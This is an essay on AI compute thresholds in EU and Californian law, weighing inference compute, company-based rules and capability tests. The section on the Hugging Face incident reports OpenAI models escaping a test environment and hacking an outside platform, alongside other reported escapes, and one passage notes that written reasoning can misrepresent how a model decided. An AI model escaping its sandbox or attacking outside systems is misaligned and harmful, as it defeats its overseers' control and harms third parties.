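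A company that serves its own model is the model's provider. A software firm that builds a product on the API and sells it in the EU is the provider of an AI system, and has serious duties only if the system is high-risk. A hospital that buys such a product is a deployer, but if it builds the tool itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is also a provider. A university that uses an open-weight model to grade students may be deploying a high-risk system, but it probably isn't if it uses the same model on the same hardware to search for proofs.

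None of these roles depends on how much inference anyone uses. The law also requires deployers to do only things they can do, such as reading instructions and keeping logs. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to test a general-purpose model for its ability to help with weapons.

### Keeping the work with the developer

Supporters of counting inference can reply that the law could classify a model by the largest inference budget its developer's product allows, so the duty need not depend on what each user does. If a company sells a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and offers a mode that uses 1,000 times the normal inference, the law would classify the model by its equivalent training compute in that mode. The company knows this limit before release, which solves the timing problem. It also knows the model's size and can run the tests.

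The EU already takes this approach in part. Ord reports that its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which helps providers show compliance with the AI Act, requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess the most advanced models. Training compute still determines which models the systemic-risk rules cover by default, while inference compute affects how developers have to test them. This keeps everything on Heim and Koessler's list, but it doesn't help with a model that stays below the training threshold.

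A rule based on the product's maximum fully covers the company that serves its own model, but only partly covers the hospital and the software firm, because they can chain many calls that are each within the limit. A developer might set a low limit to avoid the threshold and leave its customers to do the repeated sampling.

For a similar problem with fine-tuning, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers build "buffers", or extra margin for changes that customers are likely to make, into their safety work. A developer could do the same for inference by testing at ten times the compute budget it sells. By Ord's rule of thumb, that margin is equivalent to about five times the training compute. It would cover ordinary retries but not a customer who samples 1,000 times.

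The university needs a different solution, because the developer of an open-weight model sells no product with a limit. The developer could state in the model's documentation how much inference it used in its safety tests. Williams and colleagues propose that licences and model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits) should specify "safe parameters" for modifications and the point at which a user is likely to leave the tested range. Adding the same information for inference would take little extra work. A researcher who planned a search 10,000 times longer than anything the developer had tested would then know to take more care. Software firms that use a model through an API would also benefit from this information.

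Disclosure would help careful users but would not stop malicious ones. In the EU it would also require a change in the law, because developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to provide technical documentation to firms that build on them. DeepSeek-R1, the kind of model for which a tested budget would be most useful, is below that threshold. A developer also could not easily turn the tested budget into a binding limit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model can lose its open-source status if its licence restricts use, with an exception for proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses. It is unclear whether a cap on inference would qualify for that exception.

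Deployers already have duties, in AI and elsewhere, which is one reply to the idea that they shouldn't have any. The EU's rules could even impose an inference limit on deployers without a new threshold. If the provider of a high-risk diagnostic tool wrote in its instructions that it had tested the tool with up to 50 calls per patient, the hospital's existing duty to follow the instructions would cover that limit once the rules took effect. The hospital could comply by counting calls and wouldn't need to count FLOP, which it can't do.

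This works for the hospital, and for the university when it grades students. It doesn't cover a software firm whose product is not high-risk, or a university's research on an open-weight model. It also wouldn't cover a student who runs the same model at home, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties.

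## The case for regulating companies or tested capabilities

Some critics reject an inference threshold because they doubt that any count of FLOP, in training or inference, is a good measure of danger. They would base the law on the size of the company or on what the model does in tests. Others would still count compute, but only as a total for the whole company.

### Doubts about compute itself

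These doubts predate reasoning models. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argued that nobody can be sure how closely risk follows compute, that the link is shifting quickly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Inference scaling was one of Hooker's reasons for relying less on compute, though supporters of an inference threshold now cite it as a reason to count more compute.

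The same month, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, published *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that likewise argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless all adopted training-compute thresholds since then.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, raised a different objection that year in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that developers already try to get the same results with less compute because compute costs money, and that a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Companies do not usually try to become smaller, so Ball considered size a steadier basis for a law. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold.

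The complaint applies to inference too. Ball repeats a rumour that the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then in use were 80–90% smaller than at launch. If that was true, and all the parameters were active, a reply of the same length took a fifth to a tenth as much compute. A legal limit on FLOP per task would then have allowed five to ten times as many calls per task, without any change in the law.

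Compute thresholds offer small developers some certainty. In public posts in June 2026, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam criticised standards based on FLOP, and fellow researcher Yonadav Shavit defended them as a protection for smaller models. A developer that stays well below a training threshold can be fairly confident that the heaviest duties won't apply, whatever its model turns out to be good at. An inference threshold would reduce that confidence, because a customer could use enough compute to push a small model over it.

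### Regulating the company

Ball later developed the idea about company size with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

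Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, since the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring and on the company's own security. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

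The law could then cover everything the developer does that affects risk, including things that aren't properties of a model. For example, a company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify the duties, but they describe a range from publishing information about the riskiest activities to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

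A company-based law would not need to count each model's compute, because coverage would no longer depend on it. The developer would have the same duties in two cases that a compute threshold handles poorly. In the first, a company runs hundreds of small models in parallel on one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the group is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. In the second, models learn continuously while customers use them. "Training compute" might then have to include all the compute used to run them, in which case nearly every popular model would eventually exceed the threshold.

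A covered company might also have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or deploying. Between these reports, it would disclose big decisions, such as one likely to make its systems much more capable. Giving an existing model 1,000 times as long to reason could be such a decision, even though it involves no new model and no additional training compute.

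Part of their case against training thresholds is weaker against the rules in the EU and the three states, which count compute used for reinforcement learning. They use "training compute" only for the stage before reinforcement learning, and object that a threshold based on it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Their objection about inference still holds.

SB 53 already mixes model-based and company-based regulation, since its strictest duties depend on both training compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider laws that combine a model-based trigger with duties on the whole company a sensible intermediate step. California has not settled which companies to cover, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists this among the early choices that will shape the law for years. The report lists Ball, one of its advisers, as now working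 at OpenAI, which a company-based law would almost certainly cover.

The main weakness of a spending test is that it can miss a small company with a capable model. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million in chips for a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for 14 runs, or fewer in practice because companies also pay for salaries and failed experiments. A firm could still train a model that SB 53 covers and stay outside the sample law. The final run for a model like DeepSeek-R1, at 3.5×10^24 FLOP, would cost about $2.5 million at the same price. Lowering the spending threshold would catch more of these firms, but it would also burden the start-ups that the threshold is supposed to spare.

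Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the largest developers would be necessary but perhaps not adequate. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for these models. Strict limits on who may possess or use them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A company-based law also would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it heavily on rented chips, because that person spends nothing on frontier research. This is one of the cases that most worries supporters of an inference threshold.

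### Regulating what tests find

A law could instead regulate models based on what they can do when testers let them use as much inference compute as users will. The test results would then include any gains from longer reasoning, and regulators would not have to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute.

EU law already lets regulators act on tested capabilities. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's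 size, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Inference compute isn't among them, but benchmark results can reflect it. The Commission could therefore designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 for its performance when it reasons at length, even though its training compute is below the threshold.

This fits reasonably well with the Code of Practice's requirement to take inference into account in evaluations. Designation can extend the rules to a model that falls below the FLOP threshold, and the Code then discourages the developer from testing that model only with little inference compute.

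Someone has to test a model before the law can depend on the results, but the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty under the Act to test it thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers still disagree about which ones matter. They also warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. They would accept a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, but only with caution.

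Simple tests are fairly inexpensive to run, even with heavy inference. At the previous section's figure of seven cents for a reply using 1,000 times the normal inference, ten thousand replies would cost $700, or perhaps ten times that in practice. It is probably harder to find people who can design a realistic test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and who can judge the answers. Testing would become a heavy burden if every developer had to find such people, including the many whose models are nowhere near dangerous.

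That is why Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided". They want to keep training compute as a first filter and supplement it with capability thresholds, which they say might play a larger role in the future.

### Three changes without a new threshold

Caparelli Piochi accepts that inference has made training compute a poor guide to a model's ability. Instead of another FLOP threshold, the poster proposes three reforms to provide better information about models.

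- **Declared inference budgets.** The provider would state the most reasoning that a customer can make the model do in a single call. Signed specifications for the API and detailed logs would let an auditor check the figure.
- **Tests at several budgets.** The provider would run its tests for dangerous capabilities at different budgets, up to the highest one available to customers.
- **Logs of reasoning.** For high-risk applications, the provider would keep the model's full written reasoning and show it to auditors on request. It would also have to disclose any reasoning that the model does not write out, and any training that rewards particular reasoning steps, since such training can make the written reasoning a less honest guide to how the model reached its answer.

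None of the three depends on a research breakthrough, according to the poster, and the EU could add them to the Code of Practice as technical annexes. The logs would be less useful than the other two for now. Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer, and the poster concedes that nobody has solved this problem.

The budget declaration covers only individual calls, so it would miss much of what the poster's own cybersecurity agent does. If a provider declares a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 300 calls can use 30 million tokens on a task. Testing whole agents would help, but the provider would have to guess what kinds of agents its customers will build.

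Annexes to the Code would also have limited reach. The duty to test for systemic risks applies only to models that the Act classifies as posing such risk, so new rules on how to test would not cover DeepSeek-R1, the poster's main example, unless the Commission designated it. For open-weight models, where no provider controls the servers, the poster replaces the budget declaration with disclosure in the model card. Operators would learn what the developer tested, but their use of the model would not be limited. The reforms also don't cover small models trained on a stronger model's outputs, because these can gain ability without extra inference. For those, the poster proposes a separate requirement that developers disclose where their training data came from.

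### Counting a whole company's compute

Company-level accounting counts inference compute again, but for a different purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want governments and the public to be able to check whether AI companies are slowing the development of more capable systems. The relevant measure is how a company divides its compute between research and other work.

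Under this method, each company would keep a database of everything it runs. For a customer's request, the entry would record the account, model, chip type, chip time, number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. The company would convert time on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and sort the work by purpose. It would then publish the share of computing time spent on each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

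Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company.

| Purpose | Share of compute | Inference it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | The company's own research agents, attempts during reinforcement learning, synthetic data |
| Serving customers | 19% | Requests through apps and the API |
| Customer requests that later feed into training | 2% | The same kinds of request |
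| Checking for misuse | 4% | Models that monitor other models' use |
| Other research | 4% | Safety evaluations and similar work |
| Idle chips | 7% | None |

Inference appears in five of the six rows. Running a coding agent counts as serving customers if an outside firm uses it to build a website, and as capabilities research if the AI company uses it to improve its next model. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define "capabilities" research precisely and that many cases are borderline.

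This approach tries to encourage inference for customers. In a second made-up example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute (the 64% and 2% above) to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project to which Dean and Larsen also contributed, goes further. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers' inference and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else.

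This proposal is almost the opposite of an inference threshold, under which heavy use by customers would bring more duties. Lifland and colleagues mainly fear that companies will use AI to build much more capable AI too quickly, whereas supporters of an inference threshold fear what someone could do today with a modest model and a lot of compute. Company-level accounting doesn't address the second fear. A customer's long search for software flaws would count toward the share of compute used to serve customers, and a search by someone running an open-weight model would not appear in any company's report.

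### California's new bills

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that use some of these ideas. As supporters and the press describe them, neither bill would create an inference threshold, but one would count inference.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). This trigger resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but the threshold is a tenth as high. Developers above the threshold would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

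Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill keeps a threshold for models but lowers it to 10^25 FLOP. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention inference compute, and because the bill amends SB 53, the threshold presumably still counts only compute used to make a model. Inference might matter indirectly, because the cost of running research agents would help push a developer over $100 million if it counts as research spending.

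SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closer to Dean and Larsen's scheme. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports, open to independent verification, on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would therefore count inference for customers only as part of a company's total. It would cap compute used to build more capable systems, not compute used to answer customers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

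A cap on the share of compute a company uses for research would still let the amount grow. If the limit were 20%, a company that doubled its total compute could also double the compute it uses for research, as long as it found enough other work for the remaining chips, such as serving more customers.

SB 27 would probably also restrict some inference inside the company. AI agents do research by running inference on trained models, so a cap on research compute that counted only training runs would miss a growing part of the research. The exact boundary is unclear from the published summaries. Mowshowitz says that the bill would also make developers wait before using new models for AI research. This would limit how a company runs its models based on the purpose of the work rather than the number of FLOP.

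Both bills are at an early stage, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Neither bill as described would impose duties on hospitals, software firms or universities that only run other people's models, or on anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it for a month on a single problem.

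## Do training thresholds still catch the most capable models?

California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The change makes sense only if the most capable models are still among those trained with the most compute. Heavy inference might now make a lightly trained model as capable as frontier models, which would be a reason to count inference compute. Alternatively, developers might have learned to train frontier models with less compute, and a lower training threshold could then be enough.

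### How much training compute inference can replace

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, in compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range of 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, citing Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). In the October 2025 report, Ord gives the same range as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

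The range looks narrow, but it widens with every further tenfold increase. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the equivalent training compute is:

| Inference compared with normal | Lowest rate (0.5) | Ord's rule (0.7) | Highest rate (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3×10^24 | 5×10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times | 10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | 3×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 times | 10^26 | 6×10^26 | 10^28 |

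At 10,000 times its normal inference, the model might only just reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or it might exceed it a hundredfold. To match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it needs between 100 and 10,000 times its normal inference. Ord's rule puts the figure at about 720. A law that converted inference into training compute would have to use one of these columns.

The case for counting inference relies on Pistillo and Villalobos's conversion rates, which work out at roughly 0.6 to 1 in the same terms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Villalobos also co-wrote the 2023 study that Ord cites.

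Jones studied programs that play the board game Hex, and Snell and colleagues tested language models on competition mathematics in 2024. Both studies came out before OpenAI released o1, so neither measured models trained to reason at length. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat one fourteen times its size, but only on questions that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, more pre-training was the better use of compute.

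By Ord's rule, newer models need about 27 times more inference to achieve the tenfold gain that Ruiloba Portilla cites. That is far from the bottom row of the table.

### Where extra inference stops helping

The gains from extra inference are limited because it can make occasional success reliable but does little to produce abilities that a model hardly has. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries and a program can check each answer. The chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and with 500 tries it is over 99%. But if the model succeeds only once in a million tries, 1,000 tries give it a 0.1% chance.

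Repeated sampling stops helping sooner when there is no checker to pick out correct answers. A user might instead take a majority vote among the answers, but then more compute can make the result worse. If the model gives the right answer on 30% of tries and the same wrong answer on 40%, a vote among ten answers could go either way, while a vote among 1,000 will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

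Mathematics and programming gain so much because a computer can check a proof or run a test. The dangerous tasks that legislators worry about probably also differ in how easily answers can be checked. An agent looking for a software flaw can test whether its attack works. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen usually can't check the answer without a laboratory, so a thousand answers may be little better than one.

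In February 2025, Ord thought that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Getting past such a plateau took scientists and engineers a lot of work, but the labs were doing that work quickly. Ord's example is o1's successor, o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without its performance levelling off. These are two different models, and part of the improvement must come from o3's better training. The comparison shows that plateaus can move, but not what a 10,000-fold increase would do for one set of weights.

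### Strong models use inference too

Large models can use extra inference compute too, although the worry about thresholds usually involves a small model that uses it and a large one that doesn't. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and run at 10,000 times its normal inference is equivalent to one trained with 6×10^28 FLOP. The equivalent for the smaller model in the table is 6×10^26 FLOP, so the larger model keeps a hundredfold lead. The smaller model catches up only if the larger model's owner leaves it at its normal setting.

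If the small model solves a problem with a checker on 1% of tries and the large one on 10%, the small model needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of success and the large one needs 29. Each try by the large model takes more compute, perhaps ten times as much if it has ten times the parameters, so the two use about the same total. The large model has a clear advantage on problems that the small one almost never solves, which are the problems that define the frontier.

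This helps explain how Ord could become less critical of training thresholds during 2025 without any change in the exchange rate between training and inference compute. In October, he noted that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference, and he still expected the most capable models to use a lot of training compute.

Ord's February paper contains one possible exception. He writes that OpenAI's deep research, an agent based on o3 that searches the web and writes reports, "may well exceed" the performance of a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if it was technically below that threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether deep research was below it.

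The research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind reached a similar view in a 2025 essay. They criticised compute thresholds at length but expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend".

At least once, a more capable model has used less training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI focused on post-training (everything after the first large run, including reinforcement learning) because it gave better returns. OpenAI couldn't yet scale post-training enough to match GPT-4.5's total compute, so GPT-5 used less overall. Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to happen again with GPT-6. Even so, a training threshold would have missed GPT-5 only if the model's training compute had fallen below it.

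### Some training compute is worth more

GPT-5 is an example of a broader problem with training thresholds. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Total training compute was then a fair guide to ability, because nearly all of it was used for the same kind of training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since made some training compute add much more to ability than the rest.

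OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 at its high reasoning setting. Scores rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference.

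The EU and the American states already include reinforcement learning in the total, but they count each of its FLOP the same as any other. A model with 1.05×10^26 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training is above the American threshold. A model with 8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 8×10^24 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.8×10^25, is below it, even though it would probably be much better at science and mathematics.

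Part of o1's gain came from inference, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, reasons before it answers. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and supporters of an inference threshold could fairly cite part of the gain as support for their view. But o1 learned to reason well during training, so a regulator could catch it with a better measure of training.

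Regulators could give reinforcement learning more weight in the total, but nobody knows the right weight, and it probably falls as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's other example, reinforcement learning with a fifth as much compute as pre-training raised the score of a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 10% to 71% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord estimates that this reinforcement learning took roughly 10^26 FLOP and finds that performance doesn't seem to have improved much, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

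If Ord is right about Grok 4, the problem may partly correct itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. A developer that uses 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning alone reaches the American threshold. The models most likely to fall below the threshold are those whose developers got a large gain from a small amount of reinforcement learning.

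Epoch AI also lists compute that laws may not count at all, such as the compute used to train the teacher, the stronger model that a distilled model learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute, and for Microsoft's phi-4 it came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Developers also use compute to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

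This complaint applies more to President Biden's revoked order than to current EU law. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and their general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities may well cover reward models. However, they still leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

None of this compute is inference by customers. A distilled model already has its abilities when its developer releases it, so a law that counted its customers' tokens wouldn't measure those abilities. An inference threshold would help only with the last item on Epoch AI's list, the tools and programs around a model, and then only indirectly. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model much better at programming by giving it access to other software. Such an agent makes more calls, but the number of calls doesn't measure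 how much the tools help.

### Claude models below 10^26

Until recently, most of this debate relied on outside estimates, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and a few took far less compute than that. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

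This is the best evidence so far that the American threshold misses some of the most capable models. Anthropic could have released a leading model in California in 2026 without having to publish SB 53's transparency report on it, although the company publishes its own reports.

The statement includes no figure for any single model, and Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient. But the statement is easier to believe because McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, and used it to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

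McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more compute, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. This might happen even if training runs hardly grew. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

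Better algorithms don't strengthen the case for counting inference compute. Suppose two companies each train a model with 5×10^25 FLOP, and one gets a far stronger model because it has better methods. If the models are the same size and answer the same questions at the same length, they use about the same amount of inference compute, so an inference threshold wouldn't distinguish them. A training threshold of 10^25 FLOP wouldn't either, but it would cover both models, so a regulator could test them and find out which is stronger.

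Some of Anthropic's algorithmic gains may come from teaching Claude to use inference better, and McCandlish's statement doesn't separate these from the rest. Separating them would require results for the same model at several inference budgets. Even so, a training threshold of 10^25 would cover many of these models, whatever the source of their gains.

### The Hugging Face incident

The American threshold may also have had practical consequences. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California told the public that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, stronger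 bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That could be right if the models involved took less compute than that to train. But "reporting threshold" could also refer to harm. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a hack that hurt nobody wouldn't count, however much compute the models had used. In that case, lowering the training threshold or adding an inference threshold wouldn't have made OpenAI report it, and the legislature would have to change the definition of an incident.

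California seems to be considering both changes. A review by the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts, came out on 18 November. It followed dozens of recent cases in which, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review recommends wider incident reporting, state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

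Standards for every AI company would make the exact compute threshold less important. They would also burden the small firms that thresholds are meant to spare, unless the state kept the standards light for them. AB 1 takes the more conventional approach of lowering the threshold.

### Anthropic's line and Sacks's objection

AB 1's figure of 10^25 matches one that Anthropic had been recommending for months. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed applying the strictest federal duties to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold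 based on capabilities may then make sense.

But the framework's definition of a critical safety incident keeps SB 53's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. If the Hugging Face hack went unreported because it didn't meet this requirement, Anthropic's lower compute threshold probably wouldn't have led to a report.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the 10^25 FLOP threshold in October, after Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he said that the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that it would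 burden small developers while large ones could absorb the costs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

McCandlish's disclosure four days later undercut the first part of this argument. If some of the leading Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they exceed a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's figure may still be right for other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, models of similar ability differ by more than a factor of ten in training compute, and a threshold has to be low enough to cover the most efficient leading developer, or it would exempt that developer because of its efficiency.

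Whether a training threshold catches small firms depends on the rest of the law. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. Very few of them would meet the framework's financial tests of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the financial tests, the companies it covered would be large.

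Sacks did say "eventually", and the objection has some force in the longer term. As training gets cheaper, many big software companies could train a model of this size for their own products and earn more than $500 million from AI, although nobody would call them frontier labs. The compute test would then exclude few of them. The objection applies more to AB 1 than to Anthropic's proposal, because AB 1's strongest duties start at $100 million of research spending and it would require every frontier developer to assess its models for catastrophic risk.

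Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, but for a different reason. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### How long a lower line would last

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP will also become outdated, possibly soon. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that once a model has reached a given level of ability, the training compute needed to reach that level falls by an average factor of about 60 each year. The median estimate is 16. Leaving out a group of models that might have skewed the results lowers the average to 44 and doesn't change the median.

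At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^25 in seven to ten months. Other estimates are much lower. In February 2025, Ord estimated that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls by about a factor of four each year, including the effect of better chips. At that rate, the same change would take at least 20 months. The LessWrong estimate leaves out many closed models because good figures for their compute don't exist, so the higher estimates are rather uncertain.

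These estimates measure how fast other developers catch up with the frontier, not how much compute the frontier itself needs. A fixed threshold could keep catching the newest and strongest models while models with older abilities fell below it. That threshold can stay in place for a while if the law is meant to give regulators an early look at unfamiliar abilities, but it has to be lowered repeatedly if the law is meant to cover every model that could help with a cyberattack.

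Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold as technology develops, including when algorithms improve. In California, any such change requires a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic's proposal of a yearly agency review would avoid this problem at the federal level if the agency could act on its findings.

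Epoch AI doubts that updating the training compute threshold will be enough. If better pre-training were the only change, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time. But developers are changing the whole training process, and nobody understands well how the parts combine. This is a good reason to add tests of what models can do. A lower threshold could still be useful, because regulators who are unsure which models matter can examine more of them.

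Lowering the training threshold can also partly substitute for an inference threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the strongest uncovered model has been trained with just under that amount. By Ord's rule, running it with 1,000 times its normal inference makes it equivalent to a model trained with about 1.3×10^28 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25, the same increase in inference brings the strongest uncovered model to only 1.3×10^27. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten therefore lowers the limit for uncovered models by the same factor, without anyone having to measure inference.

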